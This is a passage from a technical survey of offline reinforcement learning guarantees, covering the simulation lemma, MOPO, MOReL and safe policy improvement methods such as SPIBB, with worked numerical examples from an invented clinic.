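up to a constant. Even whole trajectories don't remove the problem, although the minimum then also includes 2^H and the bound falls by a polynomial factor in H.

This doesn't contradict the guarantee for the pessimistic algorithm described earlier, which needs a class containing the value function of every candidate policy. A policy that picks the wrong action after group A has different values in the two groups, so one could tell from such a class which group each state belongs to.

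Liu and colleagues split the gap into the error in estimating values and the loss from having to act before knowing which of the remaining value functions is correct. Completeness helps only with the first. A value gap, meaning that the best action in every state beats the next best by at least Δ, can limit the second. In the example, 1/Δ² is 10,000 for Δ = 0.01 and 16 for Δ = 0.25. Their algorithm doesn't require knowing Δ in advance, whereas an earlier method required either Δ or extra experimentation.

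Regularisation can also control the second part, because the best regularised policy changes smoothly with the value estimates. With regularisation, Liu and colleagues reduce the amount of data required from order 1/ε⁴ to 1/ε², but their guarantee applies to the regularised objective rather than the ordinary return.

### One score for a whole trajectory

So far every row has contained its own reward, but a log may record only a final result, such as whether a patient recovered or a total score. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study algorithms that infer the reward of each step from such results. Their method requires a class of reward functions that contains the true one, and a class of value functions that is complete for every reward function in the first class.

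If the score is the sum of the rewards plus noise, about H⁴C/ε² trajectories are enough, ignoring constants and logarithms. A matching lower bound shows that the H⁴ factor is unavoidable even when transitions are deterministic and C is at most 2. For H = 20, C = 2 and a gap of ε = 1 on a scale of 0 to 20, the formula gives 320,000 trajectories. Ren and Xie also prove a similar guarantee for logs that record only which of two trajectories a person preferred.

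The result is very different if the score is 1 only when every step succeeds. Suppose each of 20 steps has one correct action out of two, and the behaviour policy chooses at random. The log covers the correct action well at each step, with a coefficient of 2. But only about one trajectory in a million scores 1, and the others don't show which steps failed. Ren and Xie prove that any algorithm may need a number of trajectories proportional to 2^H for this objective.

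### What a small misfit costs

In practice, no class is exactly realizable or complete. Ren and Xie's bound for total scores includes the misfit explicitly. Without constants and logarithms, and leaving out a term that disappears with enough computation, it is

H²√(C/n) + √(HCε₁) + √(HCε₂) + H√ε₁

where ε₁ is the mean squared error in realizability and ε₂ is the one in completeness. Only the first term shrinks as the number of trajectories n grows.

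Suppose H = 20, C = 10 and both errors are 0.01, which corresponds to a root-mean-square error of 0.1, or half a percent of the scale from 0 to 20. The last three terms then total 4.8, almost a quarter of the scale. The first term is 1.3 with a million trajectories and 0.13 with a hundred million, so beyond a certain point a better function class would improve the guarantee more than additional data would. The terms √(HCε₁) and √(HCε₂) contain C because the misfit, like the sampling error, may be concentrated in the parts of the state space that the log covers least.

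## What must be assumed about a learned model of the environment

An analyst can estimate the transition probabilities from the log and plan in the estimated model as if it were the real environment, instead of choosing a class of value functions. Jiang and Xie call this certainty equivalence when there are few enough states to count. Learning a model is ordinary prediction because the label in each row is the next state, which doesn't depend on the policy or on another estimated function. This avoids the double-sampling problem and the need to assume Bellman completeness.

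If the invented clinic uses the frequencies in the log with 38 treated flares as transition probabilities, the model predicts a return of 7.90 for always treating, and the true return is 7.91. But the clinic doesn't know the true return, so it needs a limit on how far the prediction can be from it.

### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma gives such a limit in terms of total-variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. In the clinic, this distance is the error in the probability that a patient is well next week. It is 0.0006 after a week under control and 0.0105 after a treated flare.

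Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, derive the lemma by switching from the model to the real environment partway through. Let W_j be the return of π when the first j transitions come from the model and all later ones from the real environment. W₀ is then J(π), and W_j approaches the model's prediction as j grows. W_j and W_{j+1} differ in only one transition, after which both continue in the real environment, so the true value function V^π gives the value of everything that follows. Adding up the differences gives

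predicted return - J(π) = γ/(1-γ) × average of (E_model[V^π(s′)] - E_real[V^π(s′)])

where the average is over the discounted path of π in the model. Since values lie between 0 and Vmax, each difference is at most Vmax times the total-variation distance. Therefore

|predicted return - J(π)| ≤ γVmax/(1-γ) × (average total-variation error along the path of π)

Exchanging the model and the real environment in the proof gives the same bound along the real path.

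For the policy of always treating, the bound is 0.24, about fourteen times the actual error of 0.017. The bound is this loose mostly because the lemma allows the values of the clinic's two states to differ by 10, while they actually differ by only 1.1.

The clinic can't calculate even the 0.24, because it doesn't know the true probabilities. Hoeffding's inequality, with a total failure probability of 5%, limits the error to 0.06 for a week under control, 0.08 for an untreated flare and 0.25 for a treated one. With these limits, the lemma guarantees only that the prediction is off by at most 9.2 on a scale of 0 to 10.

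### A one per cent error at every step

Suppose γ = 0.99, returns lie between 0 and 100, and the model has a total-variation error of 1% at every state-action pair. The bound is 0.99 × 100/0.01 × 0.01 = 99, which is almost vacuous. An error of 0.01 in every reward would change the return by at most 1, because reward errors don't affect which states come later.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove that the worst-case error here is 49.7. In their example, the real environment gives a reward of 1 at every step. In the model, each step has a 1% chance of leading to a state where the reward is 0 forever, so the model predicts 50.3 instead of 100. The usual proof adds 1% of misplaced probability at each step, which would come to 200% after 200 steps. The true figure is 87%, because the model can enter the zero-reward state only once.

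The better bound requires the model's error to be at most 1% at every state-action pair. If only the average error is 1%, the predicted return can still be off by the full 99. For example, a model could be completely wrong about the first transition and exactly right about all later ones. The first step has a weight of 0.01, so the average error is 1%, but the model could predict a return of 1 when the true return is 100.

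Choosing a policy doubles the possible loss, as it does with other estimates. With a 1% error at every state-action pair, the policy that looks best in the model could be up to 99.5 worse than the optimal one. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that further improvement has to come from how a model is trained rather than from a tighter analysis.

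### MOPO

MOPO, short for model-based offline policy optimization, uses the lemma to make planning pessimistic. It assumes an estimate u(s, a) that is at least as large as the model's error at every state-action pair, which Yu and colleagues call an admissible error estimator. The algorithm replaces each reward with

r(s, a) - λu(s, a), where λ = γVmax

and then looks for the best policy in the model. By the simulation lemma, the penalised return of any policy is at most its true return. The same argument as for pessimistic value iteration then gives

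J(π̂) ≥ max over π of [ J(π) - 2γVmax/(1-γ) × (average of u along the path of π in the model) ]

Unlike most coverage coefficients, the average in this bound can be calculated for any given policy, because the path is simulated in the learned model. Finding a valid u is harder.

The clinic has one, because it can use the Hoeffding limits. With λ = 9, these limits give the same penalties as the simple version of pessimistic value iteration. The penalised return is -1.3 for always treating and -0.5 for always waiting, so MOPO chooses to wait. Both values are valid lower bounds, but they are uninformative because no return can be below 0.

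The clinic could use a smaller λ of 2 if it knew that the values of its two states never differ by more than 2.2 under any policy. MOPO would then choose treatment and guarantee a return of at least 5.9. Yu and colleagues consider a related assumption, that similar states have similar values, but note that it is generally impossible to verify. They prefer the total-variation version because it requires only bounded rewards.

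### MOReL

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a cut-off instead of a gradual penalty. Its detector marks a state-action pair as known if it can guarantee that the model's total-variation error there is at most α. Every other pair counts as unknown, even if the model is accurate there. In the modified model, an unknown pair leads to an artificial state called HALT, where the agent receives the lowest possible reward forever.

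For rewards between 0 and 1, a known distribution of starting states and exact planning, their theorem limits the gap to the optimal policy to

2γVmax/(1-γ) × α + Vmax × E[γ^T]

where T is the number of steps before the optimal policy first reaches an unknown pair in the real environment. With γ = 0.99, the second term is 37 if this happens after 100 steps and 5 if it happens after 300.

The first term is 198 for α = 0.01 and 20 for α = 0.001. For a state-action pair with two possible next states, we need about 1.8 million rows of that pair alone to guarantee an error of at most 0.001 with 95% confidence using Hoeffding's inequality.

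Kidambi and colleagues also prove a finite-sample version for an ideal detector. Its bound on the sampling error contains the inverse of the smallest transition probability (10% in the clinic) and the inverse square root of the smallest share in the log (3.8%). With the unspecified constant set to 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound falls to 1 at about 740 million patients.

Some loss from missing data is unavoidable, and Kidambi and colleagues show that their upper bound on it is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. If the optimal policy spends 0.2% of its time in state-action pairs missing from the log and γ = 0.99, the upper bound on the loss is 20 even with unlimited data, while the lower bound for the worst environment is 0.54.

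### What the programs use as an error estimate

In the experiments, both programs use an ensemble, which is a set of neural networks trained on the same log from different random starting weights. MOReL's detector takes the largest distance between any two of four networks' predictions and compares it with a threshold that the user tunes. This distance isn't a guaranteed limit on the error, because the networks can make similar predictions that are all wrong. In the earlier dosing example, every network might continue the same straight line to 3 mg, even if the drug is toxic there.

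General accounts, such as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), often say that MOPO-style methods typically measure ensemble disagreement. MOPO's original code instead uses the largest standard deviation that any network predicts for the next state, which mainly measures how random the outcome is. In the clinic, the outcome of a treated flare has a standard deviation of 0.4 whether the log contains 38 treated flares or a million, but the error in the estimated chance of recovery shrinks towards zero as the log grows.

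Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator has no theoretical guarantee, and they tune λ. For most of their datasets, they tried values of 1 and 5 and kept the setting with the best final performance. They could measure that performance by running the finished policies in a simulator, which a hospital can't do.

The theorems also fit the usual benchmarks poorly, because the simulated robots have deterministic transitions while the networks predict a bell curve over next states. The total-variation distance between a single point and a bell curve is 1, however narrow the curve. An admissible u would therefore have to be 1 everywhere, and MOReL's detector couldn't mark any pair as known for α below 1. A version based on physical distance between predictions avoids this, but it needs the assumption about similar states that Yu and colleagues consider unverifiable.

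### How well ensembles track the true error

*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) provides the most direct evidence. They trained policies inside a learned model without any penalty and kept those whose returns the model overestimated most. They then loaded each state and action from the model into the simulator and compared the model's predicted next state with the simulator's.

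The four best uncertainty measures, including those of MOPO and MOReL, had rank correlations with the true squared error of 0.58 to 0.61 on HalfCheetah, a running robot, and 0.73 to 0.79 on Hopper, a one-legged robot. Their correlations were higher, at 0.78 to 0.82, on HalfCheetah data collected by other policies, so the measures worked less well on the states that a policy reaches by exploiting the model's mistakes. Two other published measures had correlations near zero on HalfCheetah.

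The four measures were better at finding large errors. A step with an error in the top 1% received a higher score than an ordinary step 92% to 93% of the time. But such steps are rare, so most steps flagged at a typical threshold were false alarms. The share of flagged steps that had such an error, averaged over thresholds (the average precision), was 0.20 to 0.27.

Even a perfect rank correlation wouldn't make an estimate admissible, because rank correlation doesn't depend on scale. An estimate that is always a hundredth of the true error ranks every pair correctly but violates the theorem's premise everywhere. A larger λ could correct this if the ratio of the estimate to the true error were constant. But Lu and colleagues found that the best λ for one measure, the ensemble standard deviation, was 4.5 on one Hopper dataset and 37 on another. An admissible estimate would need the same λ for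 both, because γ and Vmax are the same.

The programs can still work well. Yu and colleagues compared their penalty with one based on the model's true error, taken from the simulator. On a HalfCheetah dataset of mixed quality, the average return was 6,409 with no penalty, 6,406 with their penalty, 6,449 with ensemble disagreement and 6,984 with the true error, so their penalty made almost no difference there. When the robot had to learn to jump from running data, the return was 4,017 with their learned penalty and -981 with none.

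In Kidambi and colleagues' experiments, a policy's return in the pessimistic model never substantially exceeded its return in the simulator, as the theorem predicts if the detector is valid. This is encouraging, but the experiments tested only a few policies on four simulated robots, and the theorem requires the detector to be valid for any policy the planner might choose.

On a Hopper dataset that mixed expert and less skilled behaviour, however, MOPO scored 24 and plain imitation scored 112, on a scale where 100 is expert performance. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that well-calibrated uncertainty should lead only to safe improvements, but that MOPO often fails to match the expert whose data it was trained on.

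### Sets of models instead of error estimates

A 2021 method by Uehara and Sun, constrained pessimistic policy optimisation, avoids estimating the error at each state-action pair. In the form described by Hu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, it considers a set of possible models and chooses the policy with the highest return in its worst model:

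π̂ = argmax over π of [ min over models M of J_M(π) ]

The set contains the models from a chosen class that predict the log almost as well as the best one. If the class is realizable, meaning that it contains the true transition model, the proof is the same as for the pessimistic algorithm that searches value functions, except that the simulation lemma takes the place of the argument about Bellman errors. The gap is at most

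c × γVmax/(1-γ) × √(C ln(|M|/δ) / n)

where |M| is the number of models in the class, C is the comparator's coverage coefficient and c is a constant.

The bound has the same form as for value functions, but it needs no completeness assumption. Its logarithm also doesn't include the number of policies, because the same set of models is used to evaluate every policy. With γ = 0.99, C = 10, a million models, δ = 0.05 and c = 1, guaranteeing a gap of at most 10 takes about 165 million transitions, compared with about 306 million for a million value functions and a million policies.

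The table shows how much the form of pessimism matters for the clinic. It gives the value that each method assigns to two policies, using the same log and the same Hoeffding limits.

| Method | Always treat | Always wait | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning without a penalty | 7.9 | 5.9 | Treat |
| MOPO, λ = 9 | -1.3 | -0.5 | Wait |
| MOReL, α = 0.1 | 0 | 5.9 | Wait |
| MOReL, α = 0.3 | 7.9 | 5.9 | Treat |
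| Worst model in the set | 6.6 | 4.4 | Treat |

The worst-model calculation gives a useful guarantee because it computes how much an error in the chance of recovery would change the return. MOPO penalizes the same error as if it could lower the return by the whole range of values. MOReL makes the right choice when α is 0.3, but its bound on the gap is then at least 54.

Realizability is still a strong requirement, because a model has to predict every part of the next state, including parts that don't affect the return. In the earlier construction with two families of environments, the class would therefore need a different model for every possible set of reachable states, which makes the construction hard for this method too.

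Finding the worst model for every policy can also be slow. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *DOMAIN*, say that training an adversarial model alongside the policy takes a lot of computation. They also consider neural networks' uncertainty estimates unreliable, so their method instead lowers the values learned from model-generated data and trains a classifier to decide which data to penalise most. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) stays closer to MOPO and MOReL, and proves guarantees for variants of both that start from a class of models.

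For one simple set of models, planning for the worst case requires no search over the set. Hu and colleagues consider all models in which the next state follows the estimated distribution with probability 1-ε and an arbitrary one otherwise. Planning for the worst of these gives the same policy as ordinary planning with the discount factor reduced from γ to (1-ε)γ. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the effective horizon falls from 100 to 50.3, which is also the model's prediction in Lobel and Parr's example. Because ε is the same for every action, this doesn't specifically discourage actions that are rare in the log.

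### Whether better calibration makes the premise checkable

Recent methods estimate a model's error differently but rely on the same premise. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies a MOPO-style penalty to learning for real robots, penalizing epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, rather than the randomness of outcomes. This is closer to what the theorem needs, but the theorem requires an upper bound on the error, and a better-targeted estimate isn't necessarily one. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cuts off predictions in regions that its model marks as unreliable, and shows that this is equivalent to planning with a MOReL-style absorbing state. A MOReL-style guarantee therefore still depends on marking the right regions.

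An analyst can check part of the premise on held-out rows. If transitions are deterministic, each row shows the model's exact error for that state and action. If they are random, the total-variation error can't be calculated unless the same state and action occur many times, but the analyst can still check whether the model's 90% prediction intervals contain about 90% of held-out outcomes on average.

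But held-out rows come from the old policy, so an error estimate can be well calibrated on them and still be far too small for actions that the log rarely or never contains, where the penalty matters most. Lu and colleagues could measure errors for such actions because they could put a simulated robot into any state and try the action, whereas a hospital would have to try the treatment on a patient.

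## Guarantees of doing no worse than the existing policy

A hospital that is considering a learned policy already has one in use. It may care less about how close the new policy is to optimal than about whether it could be worse than current practice. Safe policy improvement turns this concern into a condition on the learned policy π̂ and the baseline policy π_b:

J(π̂) ≥ J(π_b) - ζ, with probability at least 1-δ

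The tolerance ζ is the largest loss that the guarantee permits, so a negative ζ means a guaranteed gain. Keeping the baseline always meets the guarantee with ζ = 0, but a useful method also has to find changes to make to the baseline.

Pessimistic algorithms already offer a guarantee of this kind, because their bound holds for every comparator, including the baseline. For the invented clinic's log of 1,000 rows, the smaller penalties in pessimistic value iteration average about 0.096 under current practice, so the learned policy's return is at most 1.9 below that of current practice. But these algorithms don't treat the baseline differently from other policies. When the log had only four treated flares, pessimistic value iteration produced a policy that stopped treating and did slightly worse than current practice. Methods designed for safe policy improvement fall back on the baseline when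 their estimates are uncertain.

### Comparing both policies in the same model

A cautious analyst might accept a new policy only if its lowest plausible return is at least as high as the baseline's highest plausible return. With the Hoeffding limits from the 1,000-row log, always treating has a return of at least 6.6 and current practice has a return between 4.8 and 7.5, so always treating fails the test. Current practice would also fail if compared with itself, because its lower limit is below its upper limit.

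The trouble, as Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, point out, is that this test can judge the two policies in different environments. In the clinic, the figure of 7.5 assumes that 96% of well patients stay well each week, while the figure of 6.6 assumes 84%. The true percentage is the same for both policies. Petrik and colleagues therefore compare the policies within each plausible model M, and look for the policy with the largest guaranteed improvement:

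max over π of [ min over M of ( J_M(π) - J_M(π_b) ) ]

The smallest difference for always treating is 0.55, which occurs when 96% of well patients stay well, treatment clears up 54% of flares and waiting clears up 38%. The clinic can therefore use the same log that failed the first test to guarantee, with 95% confidence, a gain of at least 0.55. The true gain is 1.67.

The baseline itself scores 0, so the best score is never negative. The best policy may have to choose actions at random. For example, suppose there are two plausible models and two new options. The first option beats the baseline by 1 in one model and equals it in the other, and the second option does the reverse. Neither option guarantees a gain, but choosing between them with equal probability gains 1/2 on average in both models.

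The calculation is hard for larger problems. Petrik and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Even finding the worst model for one fixed policy is NP-hard. In ordinary worst-case planning, an analyst can pick the worst outcome for each state-action pair separately. Here, the choices depend on each other because an outcome that hurts the new policy may hurt the baseline just as much. The calculation is still easy for the clinic because only three probabilities matter.

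Their practical algorithm assumes that the transition probabilities for the baseline's own actions are known exactly. This makes the calculation fast, and it is reasonable if the baseline always takes the same action in a given state and has produced plenty of data. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) objects that many baselines take every action some of the time. For those baselines, the assumption removes all the uncertainty, and the method amounts to planning in the estimated model without any safeguard. This would happen in the clinic, which sometimes waits and sometimes treats.

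### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

Laroche and colleagues propose safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), which is much easier to compute. The user picks a threshold N. If a state-action pair appears in fewer than N rows of the log, the new policy takes that action with the same probability as the baseline. In each state, the remaining probability goes to the action with the highest value in the estimated model, among those with at least N rows. The algorithm then evaluates the new policy in the model, uses the resulting values to update the policy again, and repeats until the policy stops changing.

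With N = 30, the clinic's 38 treated flares are enough for SPIBB to recommend always treating. With N = 50, they are too few, and SPIBB keeps the clinic's existing practice of treating one flare in ten. It would also keep that practice with N = 10 if the log contained only four treated flares.

An identity for the difference between two returns helps to explain why copying is safe:

J(π) - J(π_b) = 1/(1-γ) × average over the states π visits of Σ (π(a | s) - π_b(a | s)) Q^π_b(s, a)

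The sum is over the actions in each state. An action that both policies take with the same probability contributes nothing to the sum, so a poor estimate of that action's value does no direct harm.

Laroche and colleagues prove that SPIBB satisfies the condition with

ζ = 4Vmax/(1-γ) × √( (2/N) ln(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ) ) - estimated gain

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and Vmax bounds the absolute value of any return. The estimated gain is the new policy's return minus the baseline's, both calculated in the estimated model.

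The factor 2^|S| comes from a union bound over sets of next states. The total error in an estimated distribution over next states is twice its largest error on any such set, and there are 2^|S| sets. The number of rows required per pair depends on the logarithm of this factor, so it grows roughly in proportion to the number of states.

An earlier theorem by Petrik and colleagues covers planning without safeguards, but its bound depends on the state-action pair that appears least often in the log. That bound would have been trivial in all of Laroche and colleagues' experiments. SPIBB's bound depends on N, which the user chooses, so pairs missing from the log don't make it infinite.

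### A threshold of ten

*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) tested SPIBB on randomly generated MDPs with 50 states and four actions. The discount factor was 0.95, and the only reward was 1 for reaching a final state. The researchers searched for the best-performing threshold and chose N = 10, which *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) had also chosen as the best compromise.

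With N = 10 and δ = 0.1, the square root in the bound is 2.93 and the factor in front of it is 80Vmax. The bound on the loss is therefore about 234Vmax minus the estimated gain. Returns in this benchmark lie between 0 and 1, so Vmax is 1 and no policy can lose more than 1. The estimated gain can't exceed 1 either, so the bound is vacuous.

Bringing the first term down to Vmax would take about 550,000 visits per pair, which is the product of 32 (a constant), 400 (the squared horizon) and 43 (a logarithm). An informative guarantee, with a permitted loss of a tenth of Vmax, would take about 55 million.

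In the clinic example, the general formula needs far more data than necessary. Subtracting 0.5 from every reward leaves comparisons between policies unchanged but puts returns between -5 and 5, so Vmax is only 5. With δ = 0.05, the theorem rules out a loss only once the first term falls below the true gain of 1.67, which takes about 184,000 treated flares. Comparing the two policies within each plausible model ruled out a loss with 38 treated flares.

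In experiments, however, small thresholds work well. Scholl and colleagues ran each algorithm 10,000 times and recorded the average return over all runs and over the worst 1%. With little data, algorithms that restrict how far the policy may move from the baseline did best on the worst 1% of runs. Algorithms that lower the estimated value of uncertain actions did better on average. Planning in the estimated model without safeguards did far worse than either on the worst 1%.

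Laroche and colleagues also tried a variant of SPIBB that can lower the probability of a rarely seen action but not raise it. If only one of four treated flares had cleared up, this variant would stop treating, while ordinary SPIBB would keep treating as often as the baseline does. Unlike ordinary SPIBB, the variant has no proof of safety, but in their experiments it was even safer and usually had higher returns.

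A hospital can't use these results to choose the threshold N. Scholl and colleagues could pick N = 10 only because they knew the true return of every learned policy, which a hospital doesn't know. It can't tune MOPO's λ for the same reason.

### Two outcomes at a time

In the 50-state benchmark, each action leads to at most four next states, but the factor 2^|S| allows for all 50. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) removes most of this excess by rewriting the MDP so that every action has at most two next states.

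Suppose a treatment leads to improvement with probability 0.5, no change with probability 0.3 and deterioration with probability 0.2. In the rewritten MDP, the first step leads either to improvement or to an intermediate state, each with probability 0.5. The intermediate state leads to no change with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and to deterioration with probability 0.4, so the overall chance of no change is still 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The intermediate state has no reward, no discounting and only one action, so every policy keeps its original return.

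The same conversion works for the log. If the treatment appears in 100 rows, of which 50 show improvement, 30 no change and 20 deterioration, the converted log has 100 rows for the first step and 50 for the second, which separates no change from deterioration. The extra rows add no information, and the converted log gives the same estimated returns as the original. Only the proof therefore needs the conversion, and SPIBB can run on the original log.

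With two outcomes, the factor 2^|S| becomes 4. The intermediate states raise the total number of states to at most |S|²|A|, and the logarithm in the bound becomes

ln(8|S|²|A|²/δ)

For the 50-state benchmark, this lowers the logarithm from 43 to 15 and the number of visits needed for a permitted loss of Vmax from 550,000 to 192,000. The original bound is better only when there are very few states, for example six or fewer with four actions.

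Wienhöft and colleagues give a second version that replaces the general inequality with a calculation specific to two outcomes. It assumes that all values of an unknown probability are equally likely before anyone sees the data. The table shows how many visits per pair each formula requires for a permitted loss of 0.1Vmax, ignoring the estimated gain, with four actions, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.1.

| States | SPIBB | Two-successor bound | Second version |
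|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 55 million | 19 million | 14 million |
| 100 | 100 million | 21 million | 16 million |
| 1,000 | 902 million | 27 million | 22 million |

The improvement is large for MDPs with many states. But Wienhöft and colleagues acknowledge that even 100 states still require over 10 million samples per pair, which they call infeasible in practice. (They put the reduction at around 100 states at a factor of ten, but their formulas give about five for the first version and six for the second.)

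They therefore tested their bounds by choosing a threshold for SPIBB by hand, calculating the ζ it implies, and rerunning SPIBB with the lower threshold for which the new formula gives the same ζ. In a gridworld with 25 states and four actions, for example, a threshold of 100 becomes 55 if γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.1. Both thresholds correspond to a permitted loss of about 56Vmax, so in this example the theorem guarantees nothing about performance at either threshold and only converts one into the other.

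They repeated each experiment 1,000 times on three benchmarks with 25 to 376 states. The lower thresholds led to near-optimal policies with less data on all three. In the gridworld, the second version began to improve on the baseline with about half as much data as ordinary SPIBB. Planning without safeguards again did much worse than the baseline in some runs.

Thresholds far below the theoretical ones can succeed because this bound, like the simulation lemma, covers the worst case, in which every estimation error changes the next state's value by as much as Vmax permits. The bound depends only on counts, so it doesn't get tighter when states have similar values or errors cancel out.

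### How the safety proof for Soft-SPIBB failed

An SPIBB threshold of 10 is abrupt, since a pair with nine rows allows no change and a pair with ten allows any change. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* replaces the threshold with a budget. In every state, the new policy has to satisfy

Σ e(s, a) × |π(a | s) - π_b(a | s)| ≤ ε

where e(s, a) is a limit on the estimation error that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of rows. The policy can move a lot of probability between well-observed actions, or a little towards a rare one.

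The safety theorem for this algorithm, Soft-SPIBB, relies on an assumption about how uncertainty changes from one step to the next. For some constant κ below 1/γ, and for every state-action pair,

average of e(s′, a′) at the next step under the baseline ≤ κ × e(s, a)

Uncertainty may grow along a patient's path, but more slowly than discounting reduces the weight of later steps. The errors at successive steps then have weights of at most 1, γκ, (γκ)² and so on. These limits add up to 1/(1-γκ), which is a factor in the published bound.

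Scholl and colleagues disprove the assumption with a very simple MDP. A starting state has a single action, which leads to one of n end states with equal probability. Suppose n = 2 and the log contains 100 visits to the starting state, followed by 50 visits to each end state. The error limits are then proportional to 1/√100 = 0.10 at the start and 1/√50 = 0.14 at the end, so κ would have to be at least 1.41, but the assumption requires it to be below 1.05 when γ = 0.95.

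An uneven split between the end states makes the average error at the next step even larger, and more data reduces both errors in the same proportion. The assumption therefore fails for every log that contains each state at least once. With n end states, the ratio of the two errors is at least √n, so the assumption fails with two end states whenever γ exceeds 0.71, and with more end states it fails at smaller values of γ.

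Scholl and colleagues also checked whether the assumption holds in more ordinary problems, using the random MDPs from the original experiments. For discount factors above 0.6, they found no combination of baseline and dataset for which it held at every state-action pair. At least two other works had already repeated the claim that Soft-SPIBB was provably safe.

The counterexample has only one action, so no algorithm could do worse than the baseline. It therefore refutes the theorem's premise but does not show that Soft-SPIBB is dangerous. In Scholl and colleagues' experiments, Soft-SPIBB did well, slightly better than the version they repaired, and another variant without a proven guarantee did best of all the SPIBB algorithms.

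### The repaired algorithm

The repair uses the identity for the difference between two returns, in which the only unknown values are those of Q^π_b, the baseline's value function. Since the baseline produced the log, an analyst can estimate Q^π_b for each state-action pair without a model, by averaging the returns that followed that pair.

Scholl and colleagues keep the budget and add one condition. In every state, the new policy's average of these estimates must be at least as high as the baseline's. Now write each true value as the estimate plus an error. The estimates' contribution to the sum can't be negative because of the new condition. The budget limits the errors' contribution to εGmax in each state, where Gmax is the largest possible size of a single observed return. With probability at least 1-δ, therefore,

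J(π̂) ≥ J(π_b) - εGmax/(1-γ)

The factor 2^|S| disappears because the method does not need to estimate a distribution over next states. The proof requires the returns for each state-action pair to be independent, but returns from overlapping parts of one patient's history are dependent.

Suppose the clinic's returns did satisfy this requirement. With rewards centred as before, Gmax is 5, so a permitted loss of 1 means setting ε to 0.02. The error limits are 0.17 for the 338 untreated flares and 0.52 for the 38 treated ones. Within the budget, the clinic can raise the share of flares it treats from 10% to 12.9%, which improves its return by 0.09. It would need about 960,000 rows in the same proportions, instead of 1,000, to switch to always treating.

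### When the bounds become useful

Scholl and colleagues examined how much data these guarantees need by setting the parameters so that each bound was meaningful and measuring how the algorithms performed. They used the Wet Chicken benchmark, which has 25 states and five actions. A boat on a river earns more reward the closer it gets to a waterfall but starts again if it goes over. Returns lie between 0 and 80, the baseline's return is 29.5 and the optimal policy's is 43.1.

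Scholl and colleagues first had to exclude SPIBB because it would return the baseline policy without far more than 10 million observations. For a permitted loss of 8 with δ = 0.05, its formula requires about 2.07 million visits per state-action pair. They print 1.83 million, which is the result for δ = 0.95.

For the repaired algorithm, ε = 0.01 also permits a loss of 8, which leaves a guaranteed return of 21.5. It was run with Hoeffding's inequality and with a version that uses the variance of the observed returns. The third algorithm, DUIPI, estimates the variance of each action's value, subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation, and reports a lower bound on the return. The table shows the average return over the worst 1% of 10,000 runs.

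| Transitions in the log | Repaired, Hoeffding | Repaired, variance | DUIPI | DUIPI's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

The repaired algorithm improves on the baseline as the log grows, but its guaranteed return stays at 21.5. The user fixes the permitted loss in advance through ε, so no positive ε can guarantee a gain, and more data only allow larger changes to the policy. Halving ε raises the guarantee to 25.5, but with a million transitions it also lowers the average return of the Hoeffding version's worst runs from 32.1 to 30.9.

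DUIPI's bound does eventually exceed the baseline's return, somewhere between 100,000 and 500,000 transitions. But DUIPI is the least rigorous of the three methods, because it treats the values as normally distributed, ignores correlations between state-action pairs and approximates how errors spread from one value to the next. Every bound held in every run of this experiment, although the parameters allowed failure in 1% of runs. This suggests the bounds are loose, but it doesn't show that DUIPI's approximations would hold elsewhere.

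### When nobody has written the baseline down

SPIBB needs the baseline's probability for every action it copies. A company can look this up in its own software, but a hospital's baseline is whatever its doctors do. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate it from the frequencies in the log and prove that the permitted loss then increases by

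2Rmax/(1-γ) × √( (3|S||A| + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / (2n) )

where Rmax is the largest possible reward, n is the number of trajectories, and the failure probability rises from δ to δ + 2δ′. The proof treats the data as independent of the baseline estimated from them, on the argument that the actual dependence can only make the error smaller.

Changing SPIBB's threshold doesn't reduce this term. Simão and colleagues explain that the term is necessary because without it, one could take an empty log, pretend an optimal policy had produced it, and expect to improve on that policy. The term depends on the number of trajectories, not rows, because later states in a trajectory depend on earlier ones.

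If an analyst sorted the 14,453 patients in OVISS into 50 states with two possible actions, this term would be about 21Rmax for γ = 0.99 and δ′ = 0.05. Returns can be as high as 100Rmax, so the bound would allow a substantial loss but would not be vacuous. For random MDPs with 50 states, four actions and γ = 0.95, the term is 15.6 even with 2,000 trajectories, the largest number in Simão and colleagues' experiments, although no return exceeds 1.

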